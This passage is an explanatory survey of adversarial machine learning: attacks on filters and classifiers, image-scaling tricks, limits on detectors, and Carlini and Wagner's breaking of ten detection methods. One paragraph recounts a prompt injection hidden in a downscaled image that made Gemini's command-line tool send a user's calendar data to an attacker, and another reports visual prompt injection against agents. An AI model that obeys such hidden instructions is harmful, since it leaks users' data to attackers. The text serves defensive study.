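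An independent measurement helps in a similar way. Suppose the tank has a fourth thermometer on separate wiring, which also reads 10.0. Adding 2 degrees to each of the first three readings then raises the sum of squares to 3.02. A smaller attack can still get through, because adding c to those three readings raises the sum by 0.75c². With the alarm set at 0.1, the attacker can add up to about 0.33 degrees without triggering it.

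Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that guards against faulty meters by adding phasor measurement units, a newer type of grid instrument, so that each important reading has another to confirm it. This helps against an attacker only if the attacker can't alter the new instruments too. Otherwise the new instruments only add rows to H, and the attacker calculates Hc from the larger table.

A filter can also compare each reading with earlier ones and limit how fast a value may change. A limit of 0.1 degrees a minute would catch an attacker who added 2 degrees at once. An attacker who added 0.1 degrees every minute could still add 2 degrees over 20 minutes if the true temperature stayed steady. The delay is useful if someone inspects the tank in the meantime. A stricter limit would lengthen the delay, but it would also reject correct readings when the temperature changed quickly. If a cooling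 pump failed, for example, the operators would lose the readings just when they needed them.

### When the filter and the classifier read different inputs

A filter can check the wrong data if it parses the input differently from the classifier. Suppose a network record lists the byte count twice, first as 2,000 and then as 90,000,000. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the filter keeps the first and the classifier keeps the last, the filter approves the record based on 2,000, but the classifier uses 90,000,000. The simplest solution is for the filter to reject duplicate fields and pass on its own parsed record instead of the original text.

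A filter may examine a different picture from the one an image classifier receives, because many classifiers accept only one size of image. The widely used VGG19, for example, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the system has to shrink an 896 × 896 upload by a factor of four in each direction. The fastest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each 4 × 4 block and ignores the other 15. An attacker can take a photograph of a cat and overwrite only the pixels that will be copied, 50,176 out of 802,816, with a photograph of a dog. A filter that examines the upload then receives a slightly speckled cat, while the classifier receives the dog. A range check would not detect the change, because every pixel is within the legal range.

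According to *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020), the underlying weakness is that shrinking an image uses some pixels much more than others. Most methods blend several neighbouring pixels instead of copying one. If the shrinking factor is β and the method blends a square window σ pixels wide, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most (σ/β)². When σ is fixed, an attacker can reduce that share by uploading a larger image. In a study with 36 participants, most attack images made for two popular software libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, went unnoticed once β exceeded 5. Participants always noticed the hidden picture in images made for two methods in a third library, Pillow, which widens the window as β increases.

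The same trick can carry instructions to a language model that accepts images. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal a written command when the system shrinks them. One such picture caused Google's Gemini command-line tool to send a user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool's configuration allowed it to do this without asking for confirmation. Trail of Bits made the attack work on several other products after working out which shrinking method each one used.

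Images that are not tailored to a particular product succeed less often, unless they are shrunk severely. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated pictures with hidden text and tested them on four commercial models. They counted a success when a model failed to report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but reported it from a smaller copy. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64, 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 6.85% at 224 × 224. The pictures changed a web-browsing agent's behaviour in only about 4% of cases, so reading the hidden text did not usually lead to harm.

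The direct remedy is to shrink the image before filtering it, then pass the same array of pixels to the model. If the filter makes its own small copy with a different library, the mismatch returns. Trail of Bits prefers to avoid shrinking altogether by limiting the size of uploads. Where a system must shrink images, the company advises showing users exactly what the model receives. It considers it even more important that text in an image never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent.

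A developer can also choose a shrinking method that is harder to exploit. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each block, so an attacker has to change many more of them. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks against it that produced the wrong label every time, but the attacks altered the original so heavily that the hidden picture became visible. They also built a purifier that replaces each pixel the shrinking method would use with the median of nearby pixels that the method would ignore. It restored the original label for at least 99.6% of the attack images, and at least 98.9% of untouched images kept theirs. They attribute this rare success to the simple, fully known structure of scaling algorithms.

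That success covers only attacks on the shrinking step alone. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* combined weaknesses in the scaling, the defence and the model, and found most existing scaling defences ineffective. An attacker who can exploit the model only needs the shrunken image to be a cat with small changes that make the model mislabel it, as in the linear example above, rather than a convincing dog.

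Another approach is to look for signs of the mismatch. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that they can reliably detect attacks that replace the entire shrunken image, even when the attacker knows about the detector. For hidden text, Zhao and colleagues built a detector that checks whether an image gives consistent results at different scales. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of the clean images in the test. When attackers had one round to adapt to the detector, it reduced their success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, but a persistent attacker would have more rounds.

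Checking exactly what the model receives also has a limit, because shrinking an image destroys information. If the method averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, for example, values of 100 and 100 become 100, and so do values of 60 and 140. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this effect to construct pairs of images that have different correct answers at full size but reach the model as bit-for-bit identical data. They could construct such pairs for 17 of the 20 configurations of image-processing software they examined.

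The mathematics is close to that of the power grid. Apart from rounding, shrinking is a linear operation K, and the two images differ by a pattern D for which KD = 0. The grid's residual vector, z − Hx̂, is also a linear function of the readings, and that function maps Hc to zero. In both cases, a large change to the input leaves the result unchanged. Area scaling does not solve the problem, because averaging makes the two pairs of pixels identical. Neither the model nor a filter placed after the shrinking step can tell the two images apart. A filter placed before it can, but it would have to determine which of the lost details mattered to the answer. Accepting only images that are already the right size avoids the loss.

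## What counts as a malicious input

An input might count as malicious because

- it breaks the specification, meaning the rules for what the system accepts;
- it is rare compared with past inputs;
- it lies within ε of a legitimate input, but the classifier mislabels it;
- somebody made it with hostile intent;
- it causes a wrong or harmful result.

Each of these definitions fails in ordinary cases, and most depend on information the filter does not receive. A car that reads road signs illustrates most of these problems.

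### Breaking the specification

A specification that restricts only the input's values misses attacks that stay within the allowed range, such as the one on the linear classifier above. A developer can write a stricter specification. Evtimov and colleagues would extend the bans mentioned earlier, on projected road signs and recorded voices, to painted or printed signs and synthesised speech. They cite an experiment in which researchers made a car stop or leave its lane by projecting false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markers onto and around a road.

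The filter receives only pixels, so it can't directly check whether a street sign is real. A rule against signs on screens and synthetic speech would also exclude some legitimate inputs. Many motorways display temporary speed limits on electronic panels, and drivers have to obey them. People who have lost their voice may need a speech synthesiser to use a voice assistant.

Other printed signs are not meant to cause harm but are dangerous to obey. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found many vendors of T-shirts printed with speed-limit signs. A car should obey a speed-limit sign on the road but ignore one on a shirt, because the two differ in who put them there and where. Cases like this underlie Evtimov and colleagues' finding that many systems have no clear definition of a valid input.

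Evtimov and colleagues point out that the large image collections give a printed or projected object the same label as a real one, which makes it hard for a filter to learn the difference from those examples. In the deployed systems they examined, the methods for keeping out invalid inputs were less robust and more improvised than the models themselves.

### Being unusual

A filter can flag inputs that benign senders rarely produce. It has to measure how unusual some summary of the image is, such as MagNet's reconstruction error, because hardly any photograph occurs twice and a filter that looked for repeats of the exact image would flag nearly all of them. To get past the filter, an attacker only needs an image that looks ordinary by that measure.

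If the developer collected the training photographs in summer, a snow-covered stop sign is an unusual input, and so is a new design of sign. Defenders often can't tell whether an unusual input is genuine or an attack, which Evtimov and colleagues describe as a basic difficulty in securing learned models.

Some malicious inputs are ordinary. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs, this works about once in 20 attempts. Gilmer and colleagues also collected examples from people who had fooled a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. One person had used a granola bar and another a traffic cone.

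### Lying close to a legitimate input

Most research on evasion uses the third definition. In the form given by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, it starts from an input x that C labels correctly. An altered input x̂ is then an adversarial example if

C(x̂) ≠ C(x) and ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The permitted inputs form a region around x that researchers call the ε-ball.

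A filter cannot apply this definition because it receives only x̂, and the definition also requires the original x. Flagging every input that has a neighbour within ε to which C gives a different label would catch x̂, but it would also flag any unaltered photograph near a boundary between two labels. For example, if x is an unaltered photograph of a stop sign and x̂ is the attack made from it, they lie within ε of each other and C labels them differently, so the filter would flag both.

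An input can also meet the definition by accident. Two successive frames from a parked car's camera differ only by a little sensor noise, and if C classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly, the second counts as an adversarial example even though no attacker was involved. The definition also excludes attacks that rely on shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, because such a shift can change many of its pixel values by far more than ε.

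The ε-ball is still useful as a convention for testing. If every change within ε leaves the correct label alone, a tester who knows the label of x also knows the label of everything in the ball. A program can then generate thousands of altered photographs and score C on all of them without anyone looking at them. Gilmer and colleagues, who criticize the definition, call this "label propagation". They say the researchers who introduced the definition, including their own co-author Ian Goodfellow, intended a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

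Fixed rules also let researchers compare results. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), adaptive attacks broke more than 50 published defences, and the field responded with public leaderboards that tested every model under the same attack settings. Fixed rules do not guarantee good tests, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still finds frequent methodological flaws in evaluations of attacks. But testing is harder without them. *Position* (2025) argues that the newer problems, which involve attacks on language models, are less clearly defined than small changes to images and harder to solve and evaluate.

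### Intent and outcome

Gilmer and colleagues prefer to define an adversarial example by intent, as any input that an attacker designed to make the model err. This covers the granola bar as well as the finely altered photograph. But a filter g that sees only the input must treat identical inputs the same way. A stop sign that vandals knocked over and one that the wind blew down can produce the same photograph, so g must either reject both or pass both.

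Under a definition based on intent, a failed attack is still malicious, even if the classifier labels the input correctly. The definition also covers some inputs that a company wants to process. A security tester hired to attack the system sends inputs designed to cause errors, and if the filter blocked all of them, the company couldn't test the classifier behind it.

Under a definition based on the outcome, an input is malicious if C's answer is wrong, regardless of the sender. Applying this definition requires the correct label, and a filter that could work out the correct label of every input would make C unnecessary. The definition also includes honest inputs that C gets wrong. If C were 95% accurate on 1,000,000 benign inputs a day, 50,000 of them would count as malicious. Rejecting them might be sensible in a car, which should not act on a wrong label, but suspending the people who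 sent them would not be sensible.

Some inputs cause harm even though the classifier labels them correctly. If somebody removes a stop sign, the classifier correctly reports that the photograph contains none, and a self-driving car doesn't stop. If somebody projects a stop sign onto a wall, the label "stop sign" correctly describes the picture but not the traffic rules at that spot. The classifier has made an error only if the developer wanted it to label the traffic rules rather than the picture, and the specification may leave this unclear.

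### Attackers who ignore the ε-ball

Gilmer and colleagues argue that defences against small changes to an input seldom address a real security problem. They sorted attackers by how much freedom each attacker has and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | They found no convincing one |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, which viewers will watch even if it is cropped |
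| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam that has to deliver an advertisement, or malware that has to run |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

The ε-ball comes closest to the case for which Gilmer and colleagues found no example. Papers often motivate it with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that such an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A safe car has to handle missing signs anyway.

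Gilmer and colleagues also tested a strong defence against attacks that ignore the limit on how much each pixel can change. They chose a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to resist changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. At the time, nobody had broken it within that limit, despite many attempts. They altered only the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings unchanged. The digits remained legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack drew a straight line at a random angle across the image, and half the time it caused an error within six attempts.

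Defending against small changes can also raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes the test set attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one specially trained model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. In the earlier example, 100 inputs in a million, or 0.01%, are malicious.

Goodfellow disagrees with part of this in the paper itself. He argues that the error rate on randomly chosen inputs is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can exploit a predictable error even if it almost never occurs by chance. He also defends research on small changes as basic science that may later help with security.

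The central claim rests on a search for examples, and a single good example would weaken it. But Evtimov and colleagues reached the same view by examining deployed systems, where they found unsophisticated attacks more likely than subtle ones and just as hard to stop. The cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier also fit that pattern. A filter's good score within the ε-ball is therefore evidence about one narrow class of attack.

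### Small changes that alter the right answer

The ε-ball can also include too much. Testing with it assumes that no change within ε alters the correct label, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that this can be false for limits that researchers use.

One experiment used MNIST and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it as closely as the limit permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 automatic images and 44 of the 50 handmade ones.

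Another research group had proved that its model would keep the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of this size. Consistent with the proof, the model kept the original label on 96% of the automatic images. But its label matched what people saw in only 63% of those images and only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when someone had turned a 3 into a 5. Models more resistant to small changes generally did worse on these images, and an undefended model did better than all the defended ones.

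The same danger applies to filters. A purifier that undid every change of up to 0.4 would turn some legible 5s back into 3s.

It is less certain how far this extends beyond MNIST. A limit of 0.4 is large, about 13 times the 8/255 common in work on colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which models resisted changes that big. However, they cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about small CIFAR-10 photographs. A sufficiently small ε avoids the problem, but then the definition covers even fewer attacks.

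Tramèr and colleagues show that building an ideal measure of distance to solve this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The ideal measure would put any two images of the same digit closer together than any two images of different digits. A developer with such a measure would need only one labelled example of each digit, and could label every new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

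### A limit on every filter

Even if a developer settles on a definition and can say which past inputs were attacks, there is a limit on how well any filter, however sophisticated, can separate attacks from benign inputs.

Let P be the distribution of benign inputs and Q the distribution of attacks. For any set A of possible inputs, P(A) is the share of benign inputs that fall in A, and Q(A) is the share of attacks. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap that any set can produce:

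TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

A detector flags some set of inputs; call it A. Its false positive rate F is P(A), and its true positive rate T is Q(A). Therefore

T − F = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q), and so T ≤ F + TV(P, Q).

A detector that makes some decisions at random is a mixture of detectors that don't, so the limit applies to it as well.

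If the distance is 0.1 and the company tolerates false alarms on 1% of benign inputs, the detector catches at most 11% of attacks, or 11 of the 100 daily attacks in the earlier example. It reaches that limit only in a favourable case, such as when one recognisable kind of input makes up 1% of benign traffic and 11% of attacks.

The filter usually does worse. Suppose 20% of benign emails and 30% of malicious ones have an attachment, and the emails are otherwise alike. The distance is again 0.1. Flagging every email with an attachment gives T = 30% and F = 20%. To bring F down to 1%, the filter can flag only one in 20 of these emails, and T falls to 1.5%.

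In the extreme case, the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs at random. The attacker's input distribution Q then equals the ordinary distribution P, so the distance between them is 0 and no filter can flag the attacker more often than it flags everyone else.

Read the other way, the inequality gives the distance that a good filter needs. To catch 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms, the distance must be at least 0.89. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) works this case for detectors of machine-written text and proves a related limit for any two distributions. It concerns the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. The chance is at most

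1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

or about 0.6 for a distance of 0.1.

Nobody can calculate the distance for photographs or emails because the full distributions are unknown. A large distance also doesn't guarantee a good filter, since the set that separates attacks from benign inputs may be too complicated to find. The result is still useful because it shows that an attacker has to make Q resemble P.

Gilmer and colleagues note that if attackers commit to a method first, their inputs follow a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and learn to recognise them. An attacker who has seen the filter can choose a different distribution. In an example from the study of machine-written text, a detector looked for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the language model had added through its choice of words. It caught 99.8% of the passages with a 1% false alarm rate. After a second model rewrote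 the passages once, the detection rate fell to 80.7%, and after five rounds it was below 20%.

### When imitation weakens the attack

An attacker who makes an input resemble benign ones may have to sacrifice some of its quality or effectiveness. A spam email with no trace of its advertisement would pass any filter, but it wouldn't sell anything. The rewritten passages lost some quality, although reviewers still rated 70% of them highly for preserving the content.

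Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the trade-off for poisoning. They started from an existing attack that adds a point to the training data, placed to do as much damage as possible. It tended to put the point far from the genuine data, where simple outlier detectors found it easily. They then gave the attacker a new goal, to maximise

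damage − φ × (how far the point stands out),

where a larger φ makes the attacker more cautious. On three real datasets, including one of spam emails, most of the new attack points no longer stood out, but they did less damage.

In an artificial example with 50 genuine points and no filter, one attack point lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a filter that removed any point too far from its nearest neighbour, an attacker who knew the exact cut-off could lower the accuracy only to about 94%. The filter missed this attack, but it prevented most of the damage by forcing the attacker to stay close to the genuine data. However, a strict cut-off also removes genuine data when real-world conditions change.

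Whether the trade-off protects a classifier against evasion depends on how large a change the attacker needs. Frederickson and colleagues note that evasion attacks on deep neural networks are very hard to detect. In the linear example, changing each pixel by about 3% was enough to reverse the answer, which made the attack barely easier to detect. They argue that robust models and detectors are therefore both needed, since a model that resists small changes forces the attacker to make larger ones, which are easier to see.

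A filter can't always detect an attack from its required content, either. Malware has to run harmful code on the victim's computer, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that sophisticated malware authors already encrypt that code and vary the code that decrypts it. This changes the filter's input each time without making the malware less harmful.

### Modelling the attacker

A filter that lacks the original input can try to infer it. Suppose that of every 100 programs, 60 are malware that makes a telltale system call, 10 are malware that doesn't, and 30 are benign programs that don't. A program that arrives without the call then has a 10 in 40, or 25%, chance of being malware, and the computer runs the program.

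Now suppose that malware authors hide the call in 40 of the 60 programs that make it. Of every 100 programs, 80 now arrive with no visible call, and 50 of those are malware. The probability that such a program is malware is 62.5%, so the computer should refuse it. If the authors hide the call in only six programs, 16 of the 46 with no visible call are malware, or about 35%. The right decision depends on how often attackers hide the call, which can't be determined from the program alone.

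*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes the original input, X, from the input the classifier receives, X̂. A classifier that doesn't account for attackers uses p(y | X = x̂), which treats the received value x̂ as the original input, whereas one that does account for them uses p(y | X̂ = x̂).

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, estimate the second quantity by simulating attackers:

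1. Draw a possible original x from a model of clean data, and draw a label for it.
2. If the label is benign, leave x alone. If it is malicious, draw plausible aims and beliefs for the attacker and work out which change would serve them best.
3. Keep x if the result is close enough to the input that actually arrived, and discard it otherwise.

The system repeats this until enough originals remain, then runs C on each and averages the answers. The method works as a wrapper because it doesn't change C, but it has to call C several times for each input.

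In a test of the attacker simulation, a classifier sorted programs, each described by 76 yes-or-no features, into benign software and three kinds of malware. The classifier's accuracy was 68% on clean data and fell to 52% when an attacker could change one feature. The simulation raised accuracy to 66%. A simpler method, which treated every input one change away as equally likely to be the original, left accuracy at 52%, so the gain came from the model of the attacker.

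That result probably overstates how well the method works, because the simulated beliefs about the attacker were centred on the attacker's true aims and estimates. A real defender has to guess them. *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019) lists everything such a defender must estimate and finds only the attacker's choice of change difficult to estimate, because it involves strategy. Game theory often avoids this difficulty by assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. *Adversarial classification* (2018) observes that the defender could then calculate exactly which change the attacker would make. Gallego and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic in security, where attackers hide what they know.

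The method is also hard to compute when inputs have many features. Hardly any simulated attack then comes close to the input that arrived, so the method discards nearly all of them. Gallego and colleagues call it infeasible for images, where they instead simulate attacks during training, which changes the classifier.

The total variation limit still applies to this method. In the example above, a defender who refuses every program without a visible call also refuses all 30 benign ones. With a better model of the attacker, the defender can learn that refusing is worth it, but still can't distinguish two programs that look the same.

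### Looking beyond the input

A filter can get around that limit by using information from outside the input, such as who sent it or what another sensor shows. Suppose attackers copy benign inputs perfectly, but 95% of benign inputs and only 10% of attacks come from accounts more than a year old. The distance is 0 when measured from the inputs alone, but at least 0.85 when account age is included. A filter that flags newer accounts then catches 90% of attacks with 5% false alarms. Extra information can never reduce the distance, because the filter can ignore it. However, all the false alarms now fall on new customers, and an attacker may buy or steal an old account.

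A car's depth sensor can show that a projected stop sign is only light on a flat wall, and a map can show that no sign belongs there, although the map will be wrong when roadworks begin. Evtimov and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor because an attacker then has to fool all of them. Researchers have built objects that fool depth sensors, but these are more conspicuous and harder to make than a sticker.

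Evtimov and colleagues suggest that inconsistent classifications across video frames may be another sign of attack. When they tested physical attacks on video, the classifier's outputs varied widely from frame to frame, coming close to what the attacker wanted in some and missing it in others. They give no detection or false alarm rates for using this inconsistency to identify attacks.

It may be more useful for a voice assistant to filter commands by their source than by whether they sound human. For example, the assistant could ask the owner to confirm a purchase on their phone. That would stop a television advertisement from placing an order while still letting someone with a speech synthesiser use the device.

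A sender's history can reveal what a single input doesn't. Suppose attacks and benign inputs differ by a distance δ, and a filter examines n independent inputs from one sender, all of them either attacks or benign. It can count how many fall in the set where the two distributions differ most. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses this count to show that the distance between the two kinds of history is at least

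1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2).

For δ = 0.1, a detector that sees one input can catch at most 11% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, but 600 inputs raise the distance to at least 0.90. An attacker can spread the attacks over many accounts, or can send nine ordinary inputs with each malicious one, which reduces δ to 0.01. The filter then needs 60,000 inputs to guarantee the same distance.

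## Detectors that reject suspicious inputs

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and rejects the input if s(x) exceeds a threshold t. A good score is low for nearly all benign inputs and high for most attacks.

Developers can set the threshold t without any examples of attacks. For a false positive rate of 1%, they score 10,000 benign inputs not used in training and choose t so that 100 of the scores exceed it. This keeps the false positive rate near 1% as long as later traffic resembles those inputs. The share of attacks that score above t depends on the score and on what the attacker knows, and the total variation distance limits how large that share can be.

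### Reconstruction error and density

*MagNet*'s detectors score each input x by the autoencoder's reconstruction error described earlier, s(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖. This error can be either the sum of the absolute differences at every pixel or the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives more weight to a few large differences. In its tests on MNIST's handwritten digits, *MagNet* uses both measures and lets each detector reject at most 0.1% of the ordinary digits set aside for choosing thresholds.

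An attack that changes an image only slightly may leave this error small. For CIFAR-10, MagNet therefore adds a score that consults the classifier C. Let p be the list of probabilities that C assigns to the labels for x, let q be the list for AE(x), and let m be the average of the two lists. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q:

s(x) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

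One type of detector runs an image through an autoencoder and measures how much the classifier's probabilities differ between the original and the autoencoder's output. The difference is 0 if the probabilities are the same, and it rises as they diverge. The autoencoder barely changes an ordinary photograph, so the classifier's probabilities should barely change either. In an attack image, the autoencoder may remove some of the small changes that caused the wrong answer, which would shift the probabilities more.

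When attackers knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet's detectors and purifier together rejected or correctly labelled at least 92% of attack images in every MNIST test and at least 76% in every CIFAR-10 test. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs from 90.6% to 86.8%. The MagNet paper also reported that performance dropped sharply once the attacker knew the defence's parameters.

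Another approach estimates how closely the training examples cluster around the input. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe a detector that does this with a(x), the activations in C's last hidden layer. If C labels x "stop", the detector compares a(x) with the activations for each of the n training images s₁, …, sₙ of stop signs:

density(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖a(x) − a(sᵢ)‖² / σ²).

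A training image with activations very similar to the input's contributes almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one contributes almost 0. The constant σ controls how quickly the contribution falls with distance. The detector rejects inputs whose density is too low, so the score s(x) is minus the density.

### Disagreement between two predictions

Feature squeezing, the method that compares C's answers for an image and a simplified copy, comes from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. One way to simplify the image is to reduce the number of colours. Another is to replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours. If p(x) is C's list of probabilities for the original and p(x′) is the list for the copy, the score is

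s(x) = Σ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(x′)|.

Suppose C gives a stickered stop sign a 90% probability of "speed limit" and 10% of "stop", but gives the simplified copy 20% and 80%. The two probabilities each differ by 0.7, so the score is 1.4 out of a maximum of 2. The developer usually does not know which attack to expect, so the detector makes several simplified copies and uses the highest score.

On MNIST, one squeezer turns each pixel fully black or fully white. On a scale from 0 to 1, this undoes any change of less than 0.3 to a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Median smoothing works better when the attacker has changed a few pixels a lot, because taking the median of nearby pixels usually removes outliers.

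Xu and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5% and tested eleven attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The best combinations of squeezers caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The false positive rate on ImageNet was 8.3%, above the target.

Feature squeezing performed worst against the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks, which moves every pixel by the same amount, as in the earlier linear example. It caught only 21% of these attacks on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that this crude attack makes larger changes than more advanced attacks do, too large for the squeezers to remove. They also compared feature squeezing with MagNet at equal false positive rates. MagNet caught more of the successful attacks on MNIST (96% against 79%) but fewer on CIFAR-10 (50% against 62%).

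### A second classifier trained on attacks

A developer can also generate attacks on C and train a second network, D, to tell them from clean images. D outputs a number that is positive if the image looks like an attack and negative if it looks clean. The usual formula for turning this number into a probability is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D(x))).

Rejecting every input with a score above 0.5 is the same as rejecting it when D(x) > 0.

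The detector may learn to recognise only the particular attacks in its training data. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector of this type that reads activations from the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of clean images. A network that took the image itself as input did worse, catching 70% of attacks and rejecting 40% of clean images. None of these attacks tried to evade the detector.

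### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

Carlini and Wagner's study changed how researchers judge detectors. They took ten detection methods from seven recent papers and tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both, against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker with zero knowledge attacks C without knowing that there is a detector.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's design but not its parameters or exact training data.
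- An attacker with perfect knowledge has the parameters of both C and the detector.

Their basic attack works on C's raw scores, before C converts them to probabilities. Write Z(x)ᵢ for the raw score of label i. To make C answer with a chosen label k, the attack looks for an image x̂ that minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + c · max(largest Z(x̂)ᵢ among the other labels − Z(x̂)ₖ, −κ).

The first part keeps x̂ close to the original. The second part decreases as label k's score rises above the other labels' scores, until the gap reaches κ. The constant c balances the two parts, and the attack finds a good value for it by trial. The attack then uses the gradient to adjust all the pixels in small steps that lower the total.

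To attack a detector D as well, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more label. If C has N labels, they built a combined function G with N + 1 scores:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary labels, and G(x)_(N+1) = (D(x) + 1) × (the largest Z(x)ᵢ).

Suppose C's largest raw score is 5. If D(x) = 0.4, the extra label scores (1 + 0.4) × 5 = 7 and wins, so G rejects the input. If D(x) = −0.4, the extra label scores (1 − 0.4) × 5 = 3 and loses, so G gives the same answer as C. This requires C's largest score to be positive. The attacker runs the original attack on G instead of Z. If G labels an image k, then C also labels it k and the detector accepts it, so a single search defeats both.

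The table gives the main result for each method. Distortion is the average distance ‖x̂ − x‖ that the attack needed. Principal components are standard patterns that add up to an image, ordered by how much they vary across the training data.

| What the method relies on | What Carlini and Wagner found |
|---|---|
| C retrained with an "adversarial" label | The informed attack always succeeded, with 10% more distortion on MNIST |
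| A separate network that reads the image | The informed attack always succeeded, with 13% more distortion on MNIST |
| A network that reads C's inner layers | The informed attack defeated it with 34% more distortion on CIFAR-10 |
| Unusual weight on minor principal components | It worked only on MNIST, where attacks altered border pixels that are normally black |
| Keeping only the main principal components | The protected model was easier to attack than an ordinary unprotected image network |
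| Principal components of C's inner layers | It rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of images | It missed a set of 100 attacks on MNIST and one of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 |
| Density of activations | It failed on CIFAR-10, but raised distortion on MNIST by 86% |
| Variation in C's answers when parts of it switch off at random | The informed attack succeeded 98% of the time, with about five times the distortion on CIFAR-10 |
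| Blurring the image | The informed attack needed no extra distortion |

The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the attack image had a higher density than the original and so looked more normal by this measure.

The detector that held up best used dropout, which switches off random parts of C. It runs C repeatedly, 30 times in this test, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, which they traced to a poorly scaled objective that gave the search little guidance. When they instead looked for images that fooled many random versions of C at once, 98% got through, so testing with only the first attack would have made the detector look much stronger than it was.

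Attackers often needed only limited knowledge of a detector to evade it. Carlini and Wagner trained a protected model on each half of the training data, then attacked the second model using only the parameters of the first. Against the classifier retrained with the extra label, 98% of attacks succeeded, the same share as without the defence, and they needed only 4% more distortion.

The density and dropout detectors had some effect on MNIST, where they forced attackers to make changes large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, the changes made by informed attacks remained invisible to the eye against every method, including dropout. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test on more than MNIST, report true and false positive rates together, and show that an attack designed for the detector fails.

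### Feature squeezing after 2017

Feature squeezing was not among the ten, but another research group soon adapted the same basic attack to it by adding a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions. The group reported that the attack always succeeded on MNIST. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a different classifier and a much lower threshold. The attack then succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label would do, and 24% to 44% when the attacker needed a particular one.

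Those attackers could change pixels by any amount, and many of the digits they produced looked wrong. When changes were limited to 0.3 per pixel, their success rate fell to 1% or less. Xu and colleagues also tried randomizing the cut-off between black and white, which reduced the success rate for unlimited changes from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cut-offs at once raised it to about 47%.

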